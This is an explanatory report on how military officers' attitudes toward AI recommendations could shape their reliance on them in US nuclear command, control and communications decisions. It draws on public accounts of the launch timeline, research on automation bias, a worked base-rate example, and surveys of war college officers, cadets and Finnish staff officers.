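# How Military Officers' Attitudes Toward AI Recommendations Shape Reliance in Nuclear Decisions

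## Where could AI advice enter a nuclear decision, and who would act on it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn a nuclear-armed state of attack, prepare options for its leader and carry the leader's orders to the forces. Military officers hold most of the posts between the sensors and the head of state. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, but the president relies on officers to report an attack and draw up the options. Those officers may increasingly work with AI decision support, which is software that provides assessments, predictions or recommendations that a person can accept or reject. If they do, their opinion of the software could affect what they tell the president.

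Researchers have rarely studied nuclear officers directly. Most of the evidence on how soldiers treat AI advice comes from conventional tasks or from people who have never held a nuclear post, so its value depends on how closely those tasks resemble the jobs inside NC3. The American system is the best documented but only a partial guide to the others. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from a US think tank, note that China's system has less Cold War equipment and that India and Pakistan keep their command centers close to their political leaders.

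### From detection to launch

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components in the American system. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars then track the missile in mid-flight. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian body, warns of attacks on the continent. US Strategic Command plans nuclear operations and gives the president options. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon monitors the forces and sends out orders.

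*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute account of how these bodies would respond to a Russian missile attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reconstructed the sequence as an outside expert, so the times below are unofficial estimates. They assume the most hurried case, in which the president orders a launch before the Russian warheads land.

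| Minutes after launch | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's plume and sends the data to several command centers | Satellite and warning crews |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America | NORAD and Strategic Command officers |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and bring advisers into a conference call | Command center staff |
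| 9–10 | The president hears the threat, the options, their consequences and a recommendation | Commander of Strategic Command |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles; warning teams confirm the attack and computers update the likely targets | Radar and warning crews |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates and may consult others | President |
| 17–20 | The president names an option and proves his or her identity; the Pentagon sends the order | President, Pentagon watch officers |
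| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, and land-based missile crews set targets and send launch signals | Missile, submarine and bomber crews |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States | |

The warning teams have about three minutes to report after the first detection, and whether anyone calls the president depends on their conclusion. The commander of Strategic Command then briefs the president at about the time the radars start detecting the missiles. The first recommendation may therefore be based on satellite data alone, although the US normally seeks confirmation from two kinds of sensor.

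The conference involves less debate than its name suggests. According to Blair, some of the dozen or so senior people who should join do not get on the line in time, and the others listen silently unless the president asks for their views. The commander of Strategic Command always briefs the response options, so this officer is probably the most consequential recipient of AI advice in the chain. The launch crews check that an order is genuine but do not judge whether the warning behind it was right.

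Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. Blair's schedule leaves about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at less than ten, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best. The missiles' flight time sets the outer limit, which the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives as 30 minutes for distant launches and 15 for submarines stationed close by. On Blair's timetable, warheads from a nearby submarine would arrive before the president had finished deliberating. The launch procedure would also use up two minutes of the available time for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

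*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes a looser process than a single fast track. Leaders move back and forth between assessing the situation and working out options. A launch is possible but is not the default, and the president can always wait. Many of the crises the study considers would leave hours or days for a decision, for example after a limited nuclear strike in a regional war. The study is right that a warning does not lead automatically to a launch, but warning officers would still have to give their first judgment within minutes.

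### Three places for AI advice

Saltini and colleagues distinguish three parts of NC3 where AI could contribute: strategic warning, targeting and decision support. Each involves different officers and a different timescale.

**Strategic warning.** A 2011 Strategic Command instruction, which the government released in redacted form, describes warning work in unusual detail. Hayes cautions in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (2026) that newer rules may have replaced it. The instruction divides warning into detection (picking out a launch from background such as solar glare), discrimination (deciding whether the event threatens US interests) and notification (passing the result to command centers). AI could help with any of these, for instance by estimating the probability that a heat source is a missile or by combining satellite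 and radar tracks into one picture. The advice would go first to the crews who operate the satellites and radars, then to the NORAD desk that correlates their reports, and finally to the warning teams and their commanders.

**Planning and targeting.** Strategic Command's planners maintain prepared options with different objectives and time frames. In a slower crisis, they would adapt these to the president's wishes with help from the regional commands, which Chambers and colleagues found less prepared for nuclear planning. AI could update target lists as intelligence arrives, or generate and rank alternative strike options. Planners and the intelligence officers who supply them would receive this advice.

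AI software could support the decision itself by summarizing the situation for senior leaders, projecting the consequences of each option and perhaps suggesting a course of action. The commander of Strategic Command and the command center staff would see its output first, and the president might see some of it on a screen. In 2019 the conference still relied on voice or video links, which Chambers and colleagues compared unfavorably with the models presidents see during hurricanes. The Air Force was then leading development of a better tool.

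How thoroughly officers can check AI advice depends on how much time they have. Planners routinely refine their options in peacetime, over months if needed, and even in a crisis leaders may have days or weeks (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). A planner who doubts an AI-generated target list can rerun the analysis, ask a colleague or compare the list with last year's plan, but a warning officer with three minutes can do very little of this.

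Using AI in planning is also risky. Chambers and colleagues expect a president to draw on prepared options when time is shortest. If a planner accepts a model's poor estimate of civilian deaths, the commander of Strategic Command may repeat it to the president months later, in a one-minute briefing where nobody could recheck the calculation.

Experiments with tired or hurried operators are more relevant to the warning desk, while studies of staff officers with time to think are more relevant to planning. Neither reproduces the president's conference, where a handful of people would face a decision that no one has had to make under attack from another nuclear power.

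### What the public record shows

NC3 has used automation for decades. Saltini and colleagues list software that characterizes possible threats from sensor data, tracks the readiness of nuclear forces, presents options to leaders and composes launch messages once a human has decided. Whether this counts as AI depends partly on the definition. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes missile warning systems as rule-based AI that identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes the result to human operators for validation. It also cites Pathfinder, a NORAD program that combines data from more than 300 sensors into a common picture and lets operators assess threats faster. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, an undated policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, also describes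 simpler forms of AI as already present in early warning sensors, and treats decision support as a possible next step.

Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, appears to contradict this. He wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. He was most likely referring to newer, machine-learning systems, which derive their patterns from data and may fail on unfamiliar cases in ways their designers did not foresee, whereas rule-based programs apply rules that engineers wrote and give the same output for the same input. Even on that reading, his statement is hard to reconcile with testimony from March 2025 in which Strategic Command discussed adopting machine learning in the nuclear systems architecture.

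Plans for AI are easier to find than working AI systems. Hays (2026; a different author from Hayes) reports in *On the Precipice* that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI to tell missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings, and that designers of the next nuclear communications satellites are allowing for machine learning. The Air Force's AI-driven battle management network has no formal role in nuclear operations. Cortino and Murphy's condensed list of modernization programs from May 2026 includes new satellites, aircraft, submarines and missiles, but no AI program. Neither Hays nor Cortino and Murphy identify a machine-learning system in service that recommends nuclear options to a commander.

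Secrecy limits what outsiders can conclude from this. Hays notes that the Pentagon's rules for certifying NC3 equipment are classified, and Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they had to infer part of their account. Some of their inferences have little support. Saltini and colleagues expect a new naval data link to incorporate AI, although its manufacturer does not mention any. They also take the nuclear weapons laboratories' work with OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that AI is probably entering NC3 already, but those laboratories design and maintain warheads rather than run the warning centers. Still, with so much classified, the lack of a public example is weak evidence that no such system exists.

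### Trust, reliance and error

Writers on this subject often use "trust" for both an opinion and a behavior. Shanahan, for instance, describes automation bias as a tendency to over-trust machines. But an officer may distrust a program and follow it anyway because there is no time to do anything else. The definitions below therefore separate the opinion from the behavior, and each has an invented nuclear example.

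| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude: the expectation that a system will perform as it should | A warning officer expects the software to tell a missile plume from sunlight on clouds |
| Reliance | A behavior: acting on a system's output, or failing to act because the system stayed silent | The officer reports high confidence because the software shows a high score |
| Automation bias | Relying on an automated system more than its accuracy or the task warrants | A warning team forwards the software's assessment of an attack without looking at a radar that shows nothing |
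| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting automated advice that the evidence gives good reason to accept | A planner ignores a well-tested fallout model because a machine produced the result |
| Calibrated trust | Trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand | An officer believes the software about familiar missiles and doubts it about a new type of glide vehicle |
| Error of commission | Following wrong advice from a system | A commander recommends retaliation on the strength of a false AI warning |
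| Error of omission | Missing a problem because the system gave no alert | A crew overlooks an approaching cruise missile because the software flagged nothing |
| Aid and crutch | An aid is a system whose output users check and could do without; a crutch is one without which they can no longer do the task, or no longer try | Planners who check an AI target list against their own work have an aid; planners who have forgotten how to build one have a crutch |

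Strategic Command's 2011 instruction defines two errors roughly like these in its rules for warning of shorter-range missiles in a war zone. A "false report" is the release of a missile report for an event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria. A "mission failure" is an operator's failure to report an event that did meet them. Neither definition includes the cause of the mistake, so a false report is an error of commission in the sense above only if the operator was following bad advice from a system.

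Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. In the war zone, commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed, because troops may have very little time to take cover. For attacks on North America, the same instruction allows little error of either kind, though it states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated." How much reliance is too much therefore depends on the person's role. A soldier who runs for shelter on a doubtful alert loses only a few minutes if it is false, but the officer who briefs the president would be held to a stricter standard.

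### What a human decision leaves open

The usual safeguard against handing nuclear decisions to machines is a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot act until a person approves. The United States has adopted this as policy for nuclear use. The historical record offers good support for it. According to Chambers and colleagues, officers correctly identified every past false missile warning before it became a presidential decision. But those officers were judging older equipment, and their success does not show that later officers would be as skeptical of a program that combined all the sensor data into a single verdict.

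The rule determines who must approve, but not how much that person checks. Suppose two warning officers each report high confidence at minute four. One has compared the software's score with the satellite track and looked for a reason to doubt it, while the other has only read out the score. An inspector who looked only for human approval would pass them both. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes how a person who is supposed to make the decision can, through deference to the system, end up merely observing the AI's decisions.

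Human approval at the end of the chain also does not undo reliance on AI earlier in it. A president who never saw an AI recommendation could still depend on AI for the alert that started the conference, the estimate of what the missiles would hit and the list of options. Requiring approval cannot catch an error of omission. If the software classifies a real launch as background noise and the crew accepts the lack of an alert, nobody further up has anything to approve or reject.

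Shanahan thinks AI will almost certainly enter the intelligence and conventional military systems that inform nuclear decisions, and he warns that leaders may not know it is shaping their view of events. An officer in that position could have a very low opinion of AI and still unknowingly act on its output, because they had no reason to ask where the assessment came from.

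## How does an officer's opinion of an AI system become reliance on it?

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were asking how trust turns into reliance long before AI was involved. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on studies of pilots, drivers and plant operators, offers an influential model. In outline, people form trust in a system from their experience of it and its reputation. That trust, along with workload, self-confidence and the effort involved, shapes whether they rely on the system. People who rely on a system tend to watch it less, which limits what they learn about it and so affects how far they trust it later.

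In the model, intention comes between trust and reliance. A warning officer might believe that the software has classified every test launch correctly, expect it to be right again, intend to use its score, and report that score to the command center. Other pressures can interrupt this sequence at several points, so an officer's opinion of AI only partly predicts what the officer will do with it.

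### Where trust comes from

According to Lee and See, people may trust a system because of its record, because they understand how it works, or because they know what its designers built it to do. New users have no record to judge, but in one experiment, operators who had read a description of an automatic controller's purpose trusted it highly from the start.

An officer's reliance on a system can also depend on its reputation rather than on experience with it. People usually respond more slowly to an alarm that has been false before, but in one experiment, gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were countered this effect. A military unit's culture may influence its members in the same way. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among the US Army's Patriot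 air defense crews around the time of the 2003 Iraq War, when Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. A new operator in such a unit would probably have absorbed that trust before seeing the system make a difficult decision.

Once people have used a system, its failures affect their trust more than its successes do. Lee and See report that trust falls after a fault and recovers slowly, sometimes only partly. Recovery may be slow partly because people who have switched to manual control no longer see how well the automation is working. A small, unpredictable fault damages trust more than a large but constant one, which operators can learn to correct for. People who expect perfection may abandon a good system after its first mistakes.

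Evidence is mixed on whether trust in one system spreads to another. In the older experiments, a fault in one controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A more recent experiment with 45 people, included in Romeo and Conti's (2025) review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, suggests that users do carry trust from one AI system to the next. These results may be compatible, because the plant operators could watch each controller separately, whereas someone new to an AI system has to base their expectations on something else. If so, officers may carry their trust in office software or conventional targeting tools over to a nuclear system.

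### From trust to reliance

Trust is only one of several influences on whether people rely on a system. Self-confidence is among the best documented of the others. People who trust their own ability more than the machine's tend to do the task themselves. In a study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced drivers' reliance on it more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. A heavy workload and difficulty checking the system's output tend to increase reliance. Romeo and Conti cite earlier research finding that the harder a system's output is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it too much.

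Studies differ widely on how much of the variation in reliance trust explains. In one study of 223 dermatologists, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in how much they relied on AI advice. An older model of people running a simulated plant explained between 60% and 86% of the variation in reliance, but it also tracked changes over time and included the operators' tendency to keep doing what they were already doing. The dermatologists' task is closer to an officer's because they were judging a recommendation, while the plant operators were deciding when to switch a pump to automatic. On that evidence, most of the variation in reliance comes from something other than trust.

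People may rely on advice they think poorly of. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which radiologists rated diagnostic advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but followed it anyway. Time pressure can also increase reliance. In another experiment, 40 people made their own judgment, saw an AI suggestion and then gave a final answer. The less time they had for the final answer, the more the suggestion influenced them, although they resisted it better on a spatial reasoning task than when estimating quantities. Having only three minutes could likewise make a warning officer rely more on an AI system's advice.

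An operator may also trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but not rely on it because there is no time to set it up or a rule forbids its use. In a policy brief in Erskine, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), Zala recommends limiting what states use AI-assisted warning data for. Under such a limit, an officer could have complete confidence in the software and still have to wait for other evidence.

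Whether reliance under pressure counts as automation bias depends partly on how the term is defined. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, reserve the term for cases where contrary evidence was available, and exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. By their standard, an officer who had no time to consult a second source did not show automation bias. The fault would lie with whoever designed the procedure, and changing the officer's opinion of AI would not correct it.

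Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak automation bias, in which the user never looks at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the user sees it and defers to the system anyway. A warning officer who forwards an AI alert without looking at the radar shows the weak form, and one who forwards it after seeing an empty radar screen shows the strong form.

This distinction helps with a long-running disagreement about what causes automation bias. Some researchers regard it as a mental shortcut that saves effort, while others attribute it to excessive trust. Jovchevski and colleagues summarize experiments by Skitka and others that give each side some support. When contrary information was easy to see, people's belief that computers are superior strongly predicted whether they would follow a wrong recommendation. When the information took work to find, attention and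 effort mattered far more. An officer's opinion of AI may therefore matter most when the radar and the AI score are on the same screen. If checking the radar means calling another command center, the officer's workload probably matters more.

### Why better systems can get less scrutiny

Reliance reduces monitoring partly because attention is limited. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. Lee and See describe how people who had to monitor reliable automation alongside other work often missed its failures, while people with nothing else to do caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots did no better than novices under the heavier workload.

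Reviewers have since found automation bias also in single tasks, such as reading X-rays and heart traces, where nothing else competes for attention. Relieving a warning officer of other duties would probably help but would not guarantee that the officer checked the software.

Users who monitor a system less also notice fewer of its faults. Their trust can then keep growing even while the system makes occasional mistakes, which leads them to monitor it even less. High accuracy strengthens this cycle because users see so few errors. As a result, users can miss more errors with a more accurate system. Suppose, hypothetically, that users catch every error in the output they check. If a system is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and wary users check 90% of its output, they miss one error on average. If a better system is wrong in only 2 cases out of 100 but its users check just 20% of its output,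 they miss 1.6 errors on average. The better system results in fewer missed errors only if its users check more than half of its output.

In many jobs, a more accurate system reduces mistakes overall, because its errors fall faster than its users' checking does. The paradox concerns the occasions when the system is wrong, for which its users are least prepared. Slides from NASA make a similar point, that automating more of a task brings greater benefits when the automation works and greater problems when it fails.

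Checking a reliable system less may also be rational. Lee and See mention the argument that operators weigh the effort of monitoring against the likelihood of a failure. An office worker who stops double-checking a spell checker is probably being sensible. The same habit is harder to defend in a warning center, where a single uncaught error could contribute to a nuclear launch. The right amount of checking depends on how serious a mistake would be as well as how often mistakes happen, but in daily use people see only how often they happen.

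### What "99% accurate" means

Even an officer who wants to trust a system exactly as much as it deserves needs to know what its output implies. Accuracy figures are a poor guide to this when the event is rare. The numbers in the following example do not describe any real warning system.

Suppose sensors produce 100,000 alerts, and attacks cause 1 in every 1,000 of them. AI software flags the alerts it classifies as attacks, which include 99% of the real attacks and, by mistake, 1% of the other alerts. A second system has the same error rates.

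| | Attacks | Non-attacks | Chance that a given alert is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| One system flags the alert | 99 | 999 | 99 ÷ 1,098 = 9% |
| Two independent systems flag it | 98 | 10 | 98 ÷ 108 = 91% |
| Two systems with the same fault flag it | 99 | 999 | 99 ÷ 1,098 = 9% |

The software catches nearly every attack, but non-attacks are so much more common that the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber the attacks ten to one. An officer who reads "99% accurate" as "99% likely to be an attack" mistakes the chance that the software will flag an attack for the chance that a flagged event is an attack, which is the figure the officer needs.

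A 9% chance of a nuclear attack is about 90 times higher than the chance before the flag. That is alarming enough to justify an urgent search for more evidence, but a report of high confidence would badly overstate the risk.

The second system is useful only if its mistakes differ from the first system's. If it is independent, it wrongly flags just 1% of the first system's 999 false alarms, or about 10. If both systems learned from the same flawed data or use the same faulty satellite, the second may repeat all 999 and add nothing. If a shared fault made the second system repeat just a tenth of them, the chance of an attack after two flags would fall from 91% to about 47%. An officer who saw both systems flag an attack could not tell these cases apart without knowing how the systems were built.

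The answer also depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the share of alerts that are really attacks:

| Attacks among all alerts | Chance of attack after one flag | Chance after two independent flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | just under 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

A single flag from this system means a 99% chance of attack only if half of all alerts are attacks. Nobody knows the base rate for nuclear attack, because there has never been a missile attack of this kind. Officers have to estimate it from the political situation, and it would presumably be higher during a war between nuclear powers than on a quiet day. The same flag could therefore deserve very different responses in different weeks.

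Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet watch officer who received a false warning of five American missiles in 1983, seems to have made this kind of judgment informally. Horowitz and colleagues recount that the system reported an attack with the "highest" confidence, but Petrov put the odds at 50/50 and told his superiors it was a malfunction. With the invented software above, 50/50 would be the right estimate after one flag if about 1 in 100 alerts were attacks. Petrov credited a gut feeling rather than a calculation, and the Soviet system's error rates were certainly different, but he did not take the system's reported confidence as the probability of war.

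An officer can also go wrong by letting prior expectations influence the response to a flag. Romeo and Conti discuss three studies, one with 124 police officers, in which participants showed no general deference to AI and mostly accepted advice that agreed with what they already thought. Romeo and Conti object that this cannot explain why some people follow wrong advice despite their reluctance. Still, officers in a nuclear crisis could plausibly behave the same way, and up to a point this is reasonable, because an officer with good grounds to expect an attack should find a flag more convincing. But those grounds may come from an intelligence assessment that used the same data or the same kind of AI, in which case the officer would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

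### Which links weaken in nuclear work

In a nuclear setting, the model's link from experience to trust is its weakest. Warning crews see real missiles, including tests and space launches, so they can learn whether software recognizes a plume. But they have never seen a nuclear attack on their country, so every attack flag they have seen was false, and they cannot tell from experience whether the software would catch 99% of attacks or none.

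This one-sided experience could lead crews to distrust a good system, since false alarms are the only failures they see. But if false alarms are very rare, years of quiet could make crews complacent. Either way, they would have to base their trust largely on exercises, the system's reputation and its designers' account of how it works. Lee and See warn that trust based on rules or categories is fragile when conditions become abnormal, as they would in a real attack. Planners also have no wartime results to compare with an AI estimate of the casualties from a strike.

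Nuclear organizations also rely heavily on fixed procedures, which may weaken the link between trust and reliance. Lee and See observe that trust tends to matter less in stable, procedure-based hierarchies. If a checklist requires radar confirmation, an officer's enthusiasm for the AI may make little difference. Trust would matter more in situations the checklist didn't cover, such as a radar failure or a missile behaving in a way nobody had planned for.

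The effect of the enormous stakes on reliance is less clear. Horowitz and colleagues expect the destructiveness of nuclear weapons to make officers and policymakers cautious about automation, but they add that the safety record of nuclear operations gives reason to doubt how well bureaucracies would manage the risks. The experimental evidence is thin, and no laboratory can reproduce the fear of causing a nuclear attack or failing to report one. Romeo and Conti conclude that risk does not significantly influence automation bias, but the main experiment they cite for this involved only 40 people, who used an alerting system that was right 70% of the time. Participants in the high-risk condition trusted the system more, especially when they were busy, yet they continued to monitor it effectively. In a separate study of personnel selection, reminding people of their responsibility did not make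 them check AI recommendations more thoroughly.

High stakes can also push an officer either toward or away from relying on AI. Horowitz and colleagues describe an "always-never dilemma" in which nuclear forces must always be ready to launch on a valid order but must never launch by accident or without authority. A warning officer faces a similar dilemma, with reason to question an AI flag for fear of starting a war by mistake, but also to pass it on at once for fear of reporting a real attack too late.

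## What do surveys find about officers' trust in AI?

Since 2023, several researchers have asked officers how much they trust AI. The officers mostly preferred AI that is accurate and leaves people in control. However, almost none of the questions were about nuclear weapons, and an officer who rates a system highly in a survey may still treat its advice differently on duty.

### An experiment at two war colleges

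*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the most detailed of these surveys. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers attending the US Army War College, where he teaches, and the Naval War College. The US military draws its future generals and admirals from these colleges, so some respondents could later advise on nuclear operations, but he did not select them for nuclear experience.

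Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, a method for finding out which features of a complicated option people care about. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new military AI technology and rated each one from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The descriptions varied nine features: platform, purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, number of civilians killed, number of soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, applicable regulation and another country that had adopted the technology. Software set each feature at random, so one description might combine a very precise strike system with heavy civilian casualties and no regulation, and the next might change all of these.

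When a researcher compares averages for one feature, the effects of the others tend to cancel out because the features vary independently. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25. He then calculated the average trust in descriptions that shared a feature, and how much trust changed when that feature replaced a baseline one. For example, trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous AI and 0.68 for AI that shared control with a human, so full autonomy reduced trust by 0.09.

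The sample was small. The article's main text doesn't give its size, but *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier commentary on the same survey, reports nearly 100 responses and more than 800 ratings. Nine ratings from one officer are less informative than one rating from each of nine officers, so Lushenko adjusted his margins of error. He also describes the group as a convenience sample that does not represent the US military, the Army or the Navy. The ratings were fairly consistent, agreeing 87% of the time when officers saw the same description at the start and the end.

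### What raised and lowered trust

The table gives Lushenko's main results.

| Feature | Baseline | Change in trust | Average trust with this feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 | 0.70 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 | 0.59 |
| Use for collecting intelligence | Use for strikes | +0.07 | 0.68 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0–2 civilian deaths | −0.31 | 0.47 |
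| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 | 0.67 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 | 0.67 |

Most of these effects are modest. Precision, autonomy and regulation each moved trust by less than half a step on the five-point scale, while the highest level of civilian deaths lowered it by more than one step. Neither the platform nor which other country had adopted the technology made a meaningful difference, even when that country was China or Russia.

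Lushenko's averages suggest that officers are less skeptical of AI than he concludes. The 0.59 average for full autonomy is equivalent to about 3.4 out of 5, slightly on the trusting side of the midpoint. Of the averages he quotes, only the one for the deadliest systems is below the midpoint. Officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI that shared control with a human, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. They objected most strongly to full autonomy when the AI would carry out strikes.

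He also emphasizes international regulation, but average trust was almost the same under US regulation (0.66) as under international regulation, and the difference was not statistically significant. The officers seem to have cared more about whether the technology was regulated than about who regulated it.

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, but this result would be the hardest to apply to a nuclear warning. The officers rated the system after learning how many people had died, whereas a warning officer has to judge an alert before anyone knows the outcome. The numbers were also small by nuclear standards. One respondent objected to systems that might cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties, but a nuclear strike on a city could kill many times more.

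Precision is more relevant, because an officer could know from tests how accurate the software was. But the accuracy officers accept in a weapon might be far too low for nuclear warning. One respondent wanted accuracy above 95% for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. If attacks caused 1 in every 1,000 alerts, warning software with 5% error rates would be right only about 2% of the time when it flagged an attack.

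### Does the experiment cover strategic decisions?

Lushenko asked the officers to imagine a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI technology against a rival of similar strength. The scenario included no nuclear crisis, no leader to advise and no recommendation to accept or reject. He nevertheless presents the experiment as evidence about AI in decisions at the strategic level, where leaders debate whether to use force. His 2024 commentary described the same survey as a study of trust in AI on the battlefield and mentioned nuclear weapons as a subject for later research.

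Lushenko argues that the results should apply at every level of war, because senior officers have to connect battlefield operations with strategic aims and may judge AI by the same criteria throughout. This is plausible for some features, since an officer who values accuracy in a drone would probably value it in a warning system too. But the amount of trust could still differ. Lushenko himself cites research in which military personnel distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, so the experiment is better evidence about trust in weapons than about trust in advice to a president. He suggests that researchers who doubt his argument add scenarios about strategic decisions, such as deterrence or ending a war.

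His definition of trust also goes beyond what he measured. He defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which combines an attitude with a behavior. The officers gave ratings but did not decide to use anything, so the results concern only their expectations and don't show whether they would rely on the technology.

### Support without trust

Lushenko ran a second experiment at the same colleges in the same month, this time varying the level of decision. He divided officers into five groups (Lushenko, 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Four groups read about AI used for either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a baseline version without these details. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology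 and their support for it.

Officers had the least trust in AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Their trust was 18.8% lower than that of the baseline group, which knew almost nothing about the AI technology it was asked about. Trust was still 10.5% lower than in the baseline group when humans oversaw the strategic AI, which is the version closest to nuclear decision support because a person keeps the final say. Only the larger drop was significant in both of Lushenko's statistical tests, so the smaller one is less certain.

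Officers' support for AI did not always match their trust in it. Under machine oversight, which some scholars call "minotaur warfare," a machine makes the decisions and soldiers carry them out. Officers supported tactical AI used this way significantly more than they trusted it, and their support was about 6.5% higher than in the baseline group.

Lushenko attributes the gap between officers' support for AI and their trust in it to military culture. In Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, he says senior officers have learned to support technologies they don't trust because their leaders describe AI as essential for staying ahead of adversaries. This may be part of the explanation, but an officer might also want the military to buy a system in order to test and improve it, or because a rival already has one, without expecting the current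 version to work well. One officer in the conjoint survey wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI would be a big part of the future.

A rival's progress in AI could give officers a reason to support adopting the technology without making them trust it more. In the conjoint experiment, learning that an adversary had adopted a technology did not increase officers' trust in it. One respondent worried that China might have developed countermeasures to any AI it used itself. In the second experiment, officers who feared falling behind in an AI arms race did tend to report more trust, but this is a correlation, and general enthusiasm for AI could explain both attitudes.

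Neither experiment asked officers about nuclear weapons. If nuclear officers also support AI more than they trust it, their approval of a system would be poor evidence that they expected it to work. Officers who support modernization could help bring software into a warning center while privately doubting it. The crews who inherited it might then ignore it, or assume it was reliable because it had been approved. Lushenko raises a more extreme possibility, that officers might support handing some nuclear command to AI at the tactical level even if they did not trust it. He acknowledges that this may seem outlandish and needs much more testing.

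The *Bulletin* article does not report how many officers took part, which makes the percentages hard to judge. The two experiments may also have shared some participants, so they may not be fully independent evidence.

### Cadets and senior officers

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares US students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially ones that contributed a great deal to the mission. In a warning center, this tolerance would be dangerous because a less accurate system would raise more false alarms or miss more attacks. But the cadets were rating battlefield technology and were years away from senior nuclear posts.

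The cadets' youth is an obvious explanation for their higher trust, but not the only one. The senior officers had decades of service, and many had probably seen military technology fail. In the *Bulletin* experiment, officers with more education also reported less trust. Today's cadets may become more skeptical as their careers progress if experience or education explains the gap, but they may stay more trusting in senior posts if the cause is growing up with digital technology. A survey at a single point in time cannot show which explanation is correct.

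*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) examines the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. According to Lushenko's later summary, service members did not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. Sparrow, a philosopher, warns in the podcast against deferring to young people's views of technology just because they are used to it. Familiarity might make them wiser about AI's faults or stop them from noticing them. Henschke distinguishes how much people trust a system from how much it deserves their trust. None of these surveys can measure how much a system deserves trust, because they described hypothetical technology with no real record.

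### Officers in other countries

Turunen and Keinonen (2026) asked about reliance more directly in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed students on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025. The 134 respondents, 69% of those invited, were officers with roughly 10 to 15 years of service. One statement in the survey read, "I could directly rely on the common operational picture generated by an AI system." A common operational picture is a shared display of where forces are and what they are doing, similar in purpose to the picture that NORAD's Pathfinder program builds from its sensors.

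The officers' written answers were mostly conditional. Many said they could trust such a picture if the system had passed enough tests, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Some thought AI would make fewer mistakes than a single person when combining large amounts of data, but still wanted a human to help interpret the result. Others did not trust AI enough yet but expected this to change.

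A nuclear warning system could meet only some of these conditions because it would have no record in a real nuclear attack. An officer who held strictly to the Finnish standard would therefore never rely on it fully. Officers might accept exercises and simulations as a substitute, but the survey did not cover this.

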